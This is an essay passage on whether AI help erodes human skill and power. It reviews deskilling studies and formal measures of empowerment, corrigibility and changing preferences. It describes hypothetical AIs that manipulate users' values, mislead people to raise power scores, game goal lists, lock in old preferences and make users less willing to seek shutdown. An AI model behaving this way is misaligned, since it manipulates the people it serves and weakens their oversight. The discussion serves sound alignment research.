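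As with the engineers, how people used the AI seems to have mattered. Most said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the AI solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people had again chosen how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When AI help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The strongest evidence that the kind of help matters is still the Turkish trial, because the researchers assigned each student a chatbot.

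Few trials have long follow-up. Liu and colleagues cite one by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework did worse, and the effect lasted. Researchers have had to rely on non-randomized studies for evidence on the effects of months of professional use.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Most of the trials concern skills that people were still learning. In colonoscopy, however, experts may have lost a skill they already had. The doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous.

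Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review calls this an early signal because the study was observational. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the drop could reflect a different mix of patients, the time of year or an existing trend.

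In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

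Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might become less watchful while they use AI routinely and recover after they stop.

The result also has less reassuring explanations. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their results are also imprecise enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%. This trial wasn't randomized either, so it doesn't settle whether using AI makes skilled people less skilled.

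### When is losing a skill a loss of power?

If better trials did find a lasting loss, they would show a change in capacity, meaning that people could do less on their own. But people don't usually have to rely on their own abilities alone. Someone who takes off her glasses will fail an eye test, and nobody thinks her optician has disempowered her. The sailor in Sharma and colleagues' example, who has GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars, is in much the same position.

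Calculators are the usual example of a harmless loss. Someone who relies on one may no longer be able to do long division, but she still decides what to calculate, and she needs only a rough idea of the answer to notice that she has mistyped a number. If the calculator breaks, she can use another. Satellite navigation is a slightly harder case, because a driver who never learns the layout of her town can't tell when a route is poor. But the usual result is a longer drive, and she can still follow road signs or ask someone for directions.

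AI help is different when it removes the skill a person needs to check the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. An engineer who can't find and explain errors has to accept the assistant's code, including its mistakes.

Being unable to check the AI herself is a serious loss of power for Ana mainly when she has no independent way to check it. People already rely on experts they can't check. Most patients couldn't tell good surgery from bad, but they are better off for having surgeons, and they can get a second opinion from a surgeon with no stake in the first one. Asking another copy of the same AI would hardly count as an independent check, because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

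Ana also needs to be able to stop using the AI. Suppose she had let it draft all her contracts and had never learned to draft them herself. An outage of a few hours would be a nuisance. If the provider tripled its price, she would probably have to pay. A choice of providers would help with the price and with most outages, but it wouldn't teach her to tell a good contract from a bad one. And if her colleagues all depended on the same provider, an outage would stop everyone's work at once, and nobody could take over.

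This kind of dependence also weakens Carey and Everitt's safeguard of a vigilant user. As Ana's own skills decline, stopping would leave her increasingly worse off, so she has less reason to ask for shutdown. She makes the right choice each time, and the AI hasn't deceived her or resisted anything. Their requirement that shutdown never leave her worse off than neutral would limit this decline, but she could lose a great deal before reaching that limit.

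Losing a skill matters less if a doctor can get it back. One who has done thousands of colonoscopies might do so in a few weeks. A trainee who learned with AI from the start has no earlier skill to recover, and may not realise what she is missing. If Liu and colleagues are right that AI also makes people quicker to give up, learning to work without it would be harder for the people who most need to.

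The most serious loss would be the ability to judge one's own life. If Ana could no longer weigh her reasons for leaving the firm unless the tutor set them out for her, she would also be unable to judge whether she needed a second opinion, whether the tutor was worth keeping or which skills to relearn. She could relearn long division by deciding to practise, but this loss would damage the ability she uses to make such decisions.

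It is fairer to test whether Ana can still think her life through with different help than whether she can do it alone, since people have always done this with friends, priests and books. If a friend disagrees with the tutor, can she follow the friend's argument and say what she thinks is wrong with it? None of the trials measured anything like this. Researchers could do so by having people who have used AI for months discuss a real decision with someone new, and comparing them with people who haven't used it.

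### Feeling more capable

People who use AI every day often feel that it has made them more able. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Each kept a short video diary and then gave an interview of about two hours at home or at work. Google, which makes one of the chatbots the participants used, funded the study. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. A business owner they call Rhonda said AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She kept using the chatbot even after it left her without an investor presentation ten hours before the meeting.

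Some of these gains may well be real, and a mathematics exam wouldn't measure them. Rhonda said AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A parent in Singapore reported learning enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians were any good. These are people's own accounts, and the study can't establish that AI caused what they describe.

But the feeling can differ from measured ability for several reasons. People who use AI every day see how well they do with it but seldom find out how they would do without it. The students in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about how much they were learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and their high practice grades gave them reason to be. Encouragement can also raise someone's confidence without teaching them anything. One musician said her chatbot seemed invested in her growth and reminded her of her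 good qualities. A study of daily users also leaves out anyone who tried AI, felt worse for it and stopped.

Many participants had their own doubts. One, Travis, was glad of AI's help with data analysis but caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Few participants felt that AI gave them more influence over the job market, government or the technology itself.

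Many of the 51 depended on a single provider, with 40 mainly using ChatGPT. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another company's chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. Lila, who had long doubted her own abilities, often got stuck repeatedly revising the same work email with ChatGPT, and she believed it wrote much better than she could.

The people with the least stable lives used AI for the most personal matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and had grown apart from her friends, said AI had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She also said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". A month without the chatbot would show more than another interview about what she can now do for herself, but she would lose what had become her main source of companionship.

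## Can a measure of a person's power tell growth from disempowerment?

Exams test one skill at a time, and interviews record people's sense of their own abilities. A general measure of someone's power would be more useful to AI developers, who could train an AI to raise it or forbid the AI to lower it. Researchers have proposed several such measures, but disagree mainly about whether a person's power depends on her goals.

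### Influence over what happens next

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure they called empowerment, a word with a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It is the degree to which a person's actions determine what happens next. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) sets out their formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n)$$

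$A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the person's next *n* actions, and $O_n$ is what she observes right after the last of them. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning her actions would reduce our uncertainty about the observation. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) The distribution *p* gives the probability of each sequence of actions, and "max" means that we choose the probabilities that make *I* largest. We take the maximum because the measure concerns what a person could do. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, only potential influence counts, so someone with a car in the garage has the influence it gives her even if she never drives.

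When the effect of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. If Ana can bring about 8 outcomes, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a course lets her bring about 8 more and she keeps the old ones, she has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the AI instead did so much for her that she could bring about only 4 outcomes by herself, she would have 2 bits once it became unavailable. So empowerment rises with one kind of growth and falls with one kind of disempowerment, and it can be calculated without knowing what Ana wants.

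But outcomes can differ without mattering to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three turns to act, and an AI that decides which of her controls work. If the AI connects a board of seven switches, she can flip one or do nothing on each turn. She then has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but none brings her closer to a goal. If the AI connects the controls that lead to her goals, she can reach any of the four for certain, but there are only 13 possible histories (four goals, each reached on one of three turns, or no goal at all), or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the switches. Ana may have met something similar in an app that lets her customise everything except what it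 recommends.

Deceiving someone doesn't lower her empowerment either, because the formula depends on what her actions would do, not on what she thinks they would do. If the tutor tells Ana that schools never hire former lawyers, she won't apply. An application would still work, so her empowerment stays the same.

The number of bits also doesn't depend on what Ana wants. Suppose she would have a 0.2 probability of making partner or a 0.9 probability of getting a teaching job, whichever she tried for. The AI persuades her to want the teaching job and changes nothing else. Her actions would have the same effects as before, so the number of bits is the same, whether the AI persuaded her with good arguments or by keeping her in a crisis.

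### Attaining possible goals

We could instead measure how likely Ana is to get whatever she wants at the time, but then persuading her to want the teaching job would raise her score from 0.2 to 0.9. An AI trained on this score would gain as much by changing her ambition as by making her an outstanding candidate for partnership, and changing her ambition might be far easier. It would gain even more by persuading her to want something she is certain to get, such as staying in her present flat.

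Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid this by refusing to let the AI form any beliefs about people's actual goals. Their AI considers a wide list of goals a person might have, and works out how well she would do at each one if she pursued it. Leaving aside differences between versions of the measure, her power is

$$\text{power} = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta}$$

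where *C*(*g*) is the probability that she would attain goal *g* if it were her goal, with a discount for delay. The sum runs over every goal on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and controls how strongly the measure favours reliable success over chancy success.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this form from a set of axioms and suggests ζ = 2 as a natural choice. One axiom, neutrality, is that every goal on the list counts the same. Another is that a person has more power when she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit, while two coin tosses with four different results between them give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

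If Ana can attain *k* different goals for sure, she has log₂ *k* bits of power, so the course that takes her from 8 outcomes to 16 again takes her from 3 bits to 4. But this measure also includes a model of how well people choose, so it can register growth that adds no options. Say Ana has 12 careers open to her, but understands them so poorly that she would end up in the one she was aiming for only 40% of the time. Her power is log₂(12 × 0.4²), or about 0.9 bits. If lessons raise her success rate to 90%, her power rises to about 3.3 bits. Her empowerment doesn't change, because she has the same 12 careers open to her and her actions would have the same effects.

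Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI pursuing their measure would teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition and haven't proved it. But the AI could raise Ana's measured power just as much by correcting her every choice, which would leave her as dependent as the students with the plain chatbot. As a remedy, they suggest making the AI assume that it might at any time start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. Help that still works after the AI fails would then count for more.

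The two kinds of measure often disagree, even without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked 50 situations in each environment, once by empowerment and once by a score based on goal attainment. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58.

### Does adding up over many goals solve the problem?

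This solves part of the problem. Suppose that, besides partnership and teaching, the list contains eight goals that Ana could attain for sure. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 + 0.2² + 0.9² = 8.85, which is about 3.15 bits. The sum is the same whether she currently wants to be a partner or a teacher, so the AI no longer gains anything by talking her out of one ambition and into the other.

But it loses nothing by doing so. The measure gives Ana the same score after a year with the fair tutor as after a year with the one that kept her in turmoil, provided she would be equally good at pursuing the goals on the list. And the AI has a reason to change her personality if that would make her better at pursuing them. Heitzig and Potham note that their AI would prefer situations in which people act more rationally. Lessons in clear thinking could make Ana more rational in this sense, but so could removing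 the attachments and scruples that make her hesitate, because someone who never hesitates would attain more of the listed goals.

False beliefs can raise the score too. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about each other when the truth would make them less successful. For example, Ana and a colleague might each be willing to share their notes only if they expected the other to. If the AI tells each that the other has already agreed, both get better notes and more power. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for this kind of lie.

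A less obvious problem is that the measure gives little weight to ambitions that are unlikely to succeed. In the sum of 8.85, partnership contributes 0.04 and teaching contributes 0.81, about twenty times as much. If the AI secretly made partnership impossible, Ana's power would fall by less than a hundredth of a bit. Yet at the start of the year, partnership mattered more to her than all her other goals put together, and it had been her main ambition since school. The measure doesn't reflect this because it treats all goals alike.

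It also matters who writes the list. With one entry for "teach in a primary school", teaching contributes 0.81. With a separate entry for each of twenty schools, it could contribute twenty times that, and an AI that helped her into teaching would seem to have helped her far more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that different lists give different numbers, and that an AI maximising goal attainment could game the choice of list.

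Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI learns about people's goals and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. But this brings back the original problem. Suppose we consider only partnership and teaching, and the AI is 90% sure that Ana wants partnership. The weighted average of the squared probabilities is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.117. After the AI has persuaded her to teach instead and is 90% sure that she wants to, the average is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.733. Her score has risen by more than 2.6 bits, although she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

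So if the weights follow her changing goals, the AI benefits from changing those goals, and if there are no weights, losing a lifelong ambition barely affects the measure. Fixing the weights at what she wanted in January would protect the ambition, but it would also treat anything she came to care about during the year as unimportant. Researchers have proposed other objectives for people whose preferences change, but these involve deciding which preferences should count.

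### Harms's penalty for changing someone's values

Max Harms wants deference to human control to be an AI's only objective. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes that objective as empowering the AI's principals. Harms had earlier tried to write it as a formula that deals with changes in values directly, by multiplying the power an AI gives its principal by a penalty for altering her values.

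He defines power by how much difference a person's actions make to how good things turn out:

$$\text{power} = E[v(d) \mid \text{she acts on } v] - E[v(d) \mid \text{she acts on } v']$$

Here *d* is the outcome, *v* is the set of values used to judge it, and *v*′ is the set the person really holds in both halves of the formula. Both sets are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. In the first half, she mistakenly acts like someone who holds *v*. If the outcome still suits *v*, then it depends on what she does rather than on somebody's guess about what she would like.

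Harms illustrates this with a queen called Alice, whose values give pizza 80 points, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time, and her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time. Her power over her diet is about 31 points. If the servants always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57. But if they read her face and bring her favourite food regardless of what she orders, her power is zero, because her orders make no difference. These face-reading servants would get the highest score on a measure of how well her current wishes are met, or of how much she enjoys dinner.

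The fixed distribution removes one temptation. If power depended on the values people actually have, an AI could raise it by making those values more random. But Harms saw that the definition still gave an AI no reason to avoid brainwashing, and that an AI would reshape its principal's values completely if this gave her more power. So he added the penalty:

$$\text{corrigibility} = (\text{gain in power}) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

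Here π is the AI's policy, meaning how it would behave in every situation, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. *V* is the principal's values, so *P*(*V* | π) is how likely she is to have each possible set of values if the AI follows its policy. The function "sim" measures how similar these probabilities are under π and π₀. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 the more they differ. The other part of the formula, the gain in power, is also measured against what she would have had if the AI had done nothing.

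Suppose there is a 90% chance that achievement will still be Ana's leading value in a year if the AI does nothing, and a 50% chance if it gives her the lessons. A similarity function that Harms offers as an example puts the similarity between these two cases at 0.6. The lessons would then have to give her two-thirds more power than help that left her values alone to earn the same score. That may be a reasonable penalty for a change of this size. But the penalty depends only on how far the AI is likely to move her values, so it is the same for the fair tutor and the attention-seeking tutor if they are equally likely to end her devotion to achievement.

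### Objections to the penalty

Harms himself pointed out that the penalty discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would want on reflection, even by something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. The penalty might also encourage the AI to undo its own teaching. If the lessons had already moved Ana away from the baseline, the AI could improve its score by making her forget them.

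A reader of the proposal also objected that the penalty may stop the AI from defending people against manipulation by others, even when they ask for protection. If a cult has been courting Ana and she would probably have joined had the AI done nothing, her baseline values are those of a cult member. Warning her would move her away from those values, so the AI would incur the penalty. Harms agreed, and added that the AI couldn't even give her tools to protect herself and that in an extreme case it might manipulate her on the cult's behalf. This could happen if the evening lessons had kept her away from the cult's meetings, because the AI would then have to replace the cult's influence to return her to the baseline.

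Harms replied that the comparison should cover only a single moment. He imagines a machine that has a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for the next minute and otherwise behaves normally. The baseline would be what Ana would value if the machine froze now, which is roughly what she values already. If she asked the AI to keep the cult away, her values during that minute would be almost the same whether it helped her or froze. The penalty would therefore be close to zero, even if the protection made a great difference to her over the following year.

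This answers the objection about protection and allows conversations about philosophy, but only by making the penalty very small for anything that works slowly. The attention-seeking tutor never changed Ana's values much in any one minute. It chose a reading on Monday that would unsettle her on Tuesday, and over a year her values changed a great deal. A longer comparison would penalise more of this, but also more of what the fair tutor did. Harms considered smoothing the comparison over a longer period, but no period can separate the two tutors if they change Ana at the same speed.

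He admitted that the formula was obviously inadequate and that he didn't know of a better one. (One reader suggested giving each instruction a budget of influence instead.) He later found a worse flaw, in the definition of power itself. The definition takes a first half, in which the person's actions don't match her values, and subtracts a second half, in which they do. An AI can therefore increase the result by making the second half as bad as possible. If it could tell the two situations apart, it would score well by obeying people whose actions didn't match their values and ruining everything for people whose actions did. Since people's actions usually do match their values, it would ruin things for nearly everyone.

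Harms has since abandoned the formula, though he still thinks corrigibility is the right aim. When Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

### Can an AI avoid choosing what someone becomes?

Even a perfect formula for similarity would rest on the assumption that an AI can help someone while leaving her values roughly where they would have been. Stuart Armstrong had already argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that this often isn't possible. He imagines an ageing billionaire's valet. The billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums, which he won't have time to finish. If the valet puts charming pictures of one grandnephew on top, he is plainly manipulating the will. The valet should pick a representative selection or ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use.

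The billionaire then decides to leave his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could concentrate on administrative costs, introduce him to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) or appeal to his emotions. Each approach fits the few vague ideas the billionaire already has, but each would leave him with different values. Asking him how he wants to judge charities doesn't help much, because that is what he has asked the valet to teach him.

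An AI that could predict the effects of its lessons would be in the same position with Ana. By choosing a lesson, it would knowingly choose among the people she might become. Refusing to teach her would also be such a choice, since the AI could predict the effects of that too.

Armstrong doesn't think a ban on lies, threats and emotional abuse would be enough. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation could get the same result without breaking the ban. We would then have to judge the AI by comparing what it had led the person to believe and value with what she ideally should believe and value. But an AI that could make this comparison would already have worked out human values, so corrigibility would add little.

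The part about choice is hard to deny, and it is another reason not to forbid all influence. But an AI can foresee a result without acting for the sake of it. A teacher may know that students who read a certain book first tend to lose interest in money, and still assign it first because it is the easiest. If she would have done so even if the book had the opposite effect, she is influencing her students but not steering them. Armstrong suggests something similar when he describes more moderate forms of corrigibility. Some techniques could make an AI indifferent to certain effects it has on people, and he thinks they could at best turn its influence into a random walk instead of a directed process. A random walk could still take Ana far from where she started, but the AI would not be directing her toward a destination that suited it. However, somebody would have to choose the rule for ordering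 the books, and a developer who knew the rule's average effect on a million students could use it to steer them.

The claim that no list of forbidden methods could be complete depends on how persuasive the AI is. The persuading chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment had a real but modest effect in five minutes, far short of convincing anyone of anything. If honest methods work better for well-supported conclusions than for poorly supported ones, then banning dishonest methods protects people to some extent, even from an AI with its own agenda. Armstrong's argument applies fully only if an AI can argue honestly for any conclusion with equal success. That may be easier on questions of value than on questions of fact, because it is less clear what would count as good support for an answer about values.

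Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied in the comments that we should look at what the AI is trying to do. If he asked his AI what it wanted from a conversation and it said it wanted him to adopt a particular value, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would obey. He argued that to hide its aim, the AI would have to tell an elaborate set of lies, which further questions might expose. Armstrong answered that the valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible, and that this "wouldn't even be a lie".

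Another commenter imagined an AI with no hidden aim that offers to go through the best arguments for and against some value. It overrates certain kinds of argument, and making them easy to understand also makes them very convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers to them all and still end up with a mistaken value. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted AI that helps people in the way they want it to help, and didn't expect it to prevent every moral error. On this view, a tutor that misjudges an argument isn't manipulating Ana, just as a sincere but mistaken teacher isn't. But the AI could repeat its mistake with millions of people, far more than a teacher reaches.

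A third commenter suggested that the AI tell the billionaire about all the approaches that would convince him, and ask which he would endorse. Ana's tutor could similarly tell her that one reading list tends to make people doubt their ambitions and another tends to strengthen them, and let her choose one or ask for both. She would then be making part of the choice that Armstrong says someone has to make. This helps less if she has no idea how she would like her values to develop, because the AI's description of the lists may then determine what she chooses.

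The commenters also disagreed about which version of the user should stay in control. Christiano said it should be the current user, since an AI that keeps asking her what she wants can correct its mistakes. His critic replied that the AI may have changed what she wants in the meantime. For example, if the tutor asks Ana in June how she would like to continue, its teaching since January may have shaped her answer.

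## Whose preferences should count when the AI's own actions change them?

An instruction to give Ana what she wants is ambiguous if the AI can predict that its lessons will change what she wants. In January she wants to be a partner, and by June she would rather teach. Christiano would have the AI serve her current preferences, but that is only one possible answer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI would do under eight answers. Their framework is theoretical, and they didn't test it on people. They assume we already know how a person would score every outcome and how each of the AI's actions would change those scores, so any remaining difficulty can't come from not knowing these things.

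### Putting the person into the model

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's condition, which they write as θ (theta). It covers anything that affects how the person scores things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action *a* can now change both the state *s* and the person:

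$$(s_t,\theta_t)\ \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;}\ (s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})$$

Each condition has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps the person lives through in a different condition. So Ana in January has a view about what should happen to Ana in June, and the other way round. Over *H* steps, the AI maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

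and someone has to decide which θ goes in the formula. If the same policy comes out best whichever one we use, the decision doesn't matter. Otherwise Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because the best policy depends on a moral choice that the model doesn't supply.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original condition. Original Bob gives the AI −100 for showing him this material, and converted Bob gives it +100. The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical:

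| | Score from original Bob | Score from converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| AI shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI has three steps and Bob starts in his original condition. Its best plan is either to do nothing three times or to influence him three times, depending on whose scores we add up:

| Preferences used for scoring | Nothing, three times | Influence, three times |
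|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = **30** | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Those Bob has at each moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = **100** |
| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = **300** |

Mixed plans do worse in every row. By Bob's initial preferences, the AI should leave him alone. If each step is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment, the AI loses 100 points for converting him but gains more than that afterwards. His final preferences favour conversion most strongly, because converted Bob also approves of the first step, which original Bob hated.

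Even if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that he scored the first step at −1,000 rather than −100, moment-by-moment scoring would still favour converting him over 13 steps or more. He could exaggerate his dread with an even lower score to protect himself over longer periods, but converted Bob could then exaggerate his own scores too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end.

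They also question whether we can add one Bob's points to the other's. Suppose a person's original self gives 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influence, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer the AI to do nothing at every step. But if the person's current self scores each of three steps, an AI that does nothing gets only 15 points, while one that influences the person twice and then stops gets 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second AI gets a higher total because it has turned the person into someone who gives more points.

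### The same numbers with a philosophy course

Now suppose that in January Ana rates an evening of philosophy that questions her ambition at −100 and an evening off at +10. After one such lesson she is fascinated, and rates another at +100 and an evening off at −100. If the tutor stops, her interest lapses and her January preferences return. These are the same numbers as Bob's. Following her initial preferences would mean never giving her such a lesson, while following her moment-by-moment or final preferences would mean giving her one every evening.

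Many people who would leave Bob alone would be happy for the tutor to teach Ana. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is scrolling on her phone on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her into exercising. She doesn't want the nudge beforehand, but afterwards she is glad of it and wants more. If we think Bob should be left alone and the others shouldn't, a rule that uses only the scores must be wrong about at least one of them, because it treats all three alike. It also can't distinguish Ana's fair tutor from her attention-seeking one if both would produce the same scores.

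The model can include more information. For example, the state could record whether the AI lied, and a rule could depend on everything that happened along the way. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on what the description leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could record everything relevant in practice. Even a complete record wouldn't determine which parts matter, so a developer who wants the AI to lose points for lying has to decide that lying is wrong before writing the formula.

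### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The recommendations in this table are for Bob, starting in his original condition with three steps to go.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Recommendation for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step's score by the preferences he has at that step | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to please |
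| Final | All steps scored by the preferences he ends with | Convert him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | All steps scored by the preferences he starts with | Do nothing | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Each step scored by the preferences he would have had by then without the AI | Do nothing | Gives no weight to improvements that only the AI could bring about |
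| Constrained real-time | Real-time scores, using only policies that leave his preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | Do nothing | Rules out most teaching and therapy |
| Myopic | Only the current step, scored by his current preferences | Do nothing | Allows influence that pays off at once, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged | All steps scored by one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
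| Every possible self (ParetoUD) | No single total. The AI picks a policy that every self rates at least as highly as inaction and that can't be improved for one self without costing another | Do nothing | Often allows nothing but inaction |

Most of these recommendations look sensible for Bob, but five of them would also leave Ana untaught in the version with identical numbers.

Developers already use objectives like these, often without having chosen them. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles using the real-time objective, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles using the final objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something. Carroll and colleagues also class this chatbot training as myopic, because it optimises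 only one answer ahead. These comparisons are heavily simplified. For example, the people who rate answers during training are usually not the people the finished chatbot will influence.

### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI serving Ana's initial preferences can have a strong reason to interfere with her later ones, even though it gives those later preferences no weight. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. It will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will convert him back against his current wishes. They call this reward lock-in, adapting a term other writers use for the possibility that AI might freeze the values of whole societies.

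They give a therapy chatbot as a more ordinary example. If it learns what a patient wants while he still endorses his unhealthy habits of thought, it may encourage those habits even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will probably give the same answers.

Lock-in can also result from tiny interventions. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person making soup together in a video game, where people come to enjoy whichever job they do. The person starts out caring only about delivering finished soup. A robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to stop them from adding even one onion to the pot, even when the onion would raise their score, because they might then want to do more of the cooking. Ana's tutor would have the same reason to keep her from reading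 unsettling books.

It is also unclear which moment should count as the start. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in several sessions over up to two weeks. Although no AI was trying to influence them, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave inconsistent answers to the same case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI that always relied on their first answers would treat some random choices as convictions, and one that always followed their latest answers would treat the effects of tiredness as changes in their views.

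### The reluctant poet

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing to become one. His AI could motivate him, but if it does, he will find that he hates the life of a poet.

Judged by Derek's initial preferences, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, because those preferences score being a poet highly and don't count his later misery. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone. Under the real-time objective, the AI should not push him into poetry, because that objective counts the −10 he would give each step of his life as a poet.

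Carroll and colleagues consider pushing Derek into poetry a mistake, though they say readers may disagree with their verdicts. Many people have wanted to write something good more than to be happy, and Derek had allowed for unhappiness when he formed his ambition. It matters whether poetry makes him unhappy, as he expected, or makes him stop caring about poems. In the second case, the AI would be sacrificing him to an ambition he no longer has.

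Neither Derek's case nor Bob's is a good argument for always using later preferences. An AI that optimizes the real-time objective protects Derek from a life he would hate, but it also converts Bob. The designers would have to know in advance which kind of case they faced.

### Why not make the AI short-sighted?

If the trouble comes from the AI planning to change people, one remedy might be to shorten its horizon, the number of steps it considers when planning. With a horizon of *H* steps, the real-time objective gives $-100 + 100(H-1)$ points for converting Bob at the start and influencing him at every later step, and $10H$ for doing nothing. Converting him earns less than doing nothing over two steps (0 points against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). An AI with a horizon of at most two steps will therefore leave him alone.

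A short horizon also prevents an AI from learning some kinds of influence. If unsettling Ana's ambition takes twenty lessons, an AI that considers only tonight's lesson can't discover that strategy. But for the same reason, it can't plan a course in which a dull week on logic proves useful in the spring.

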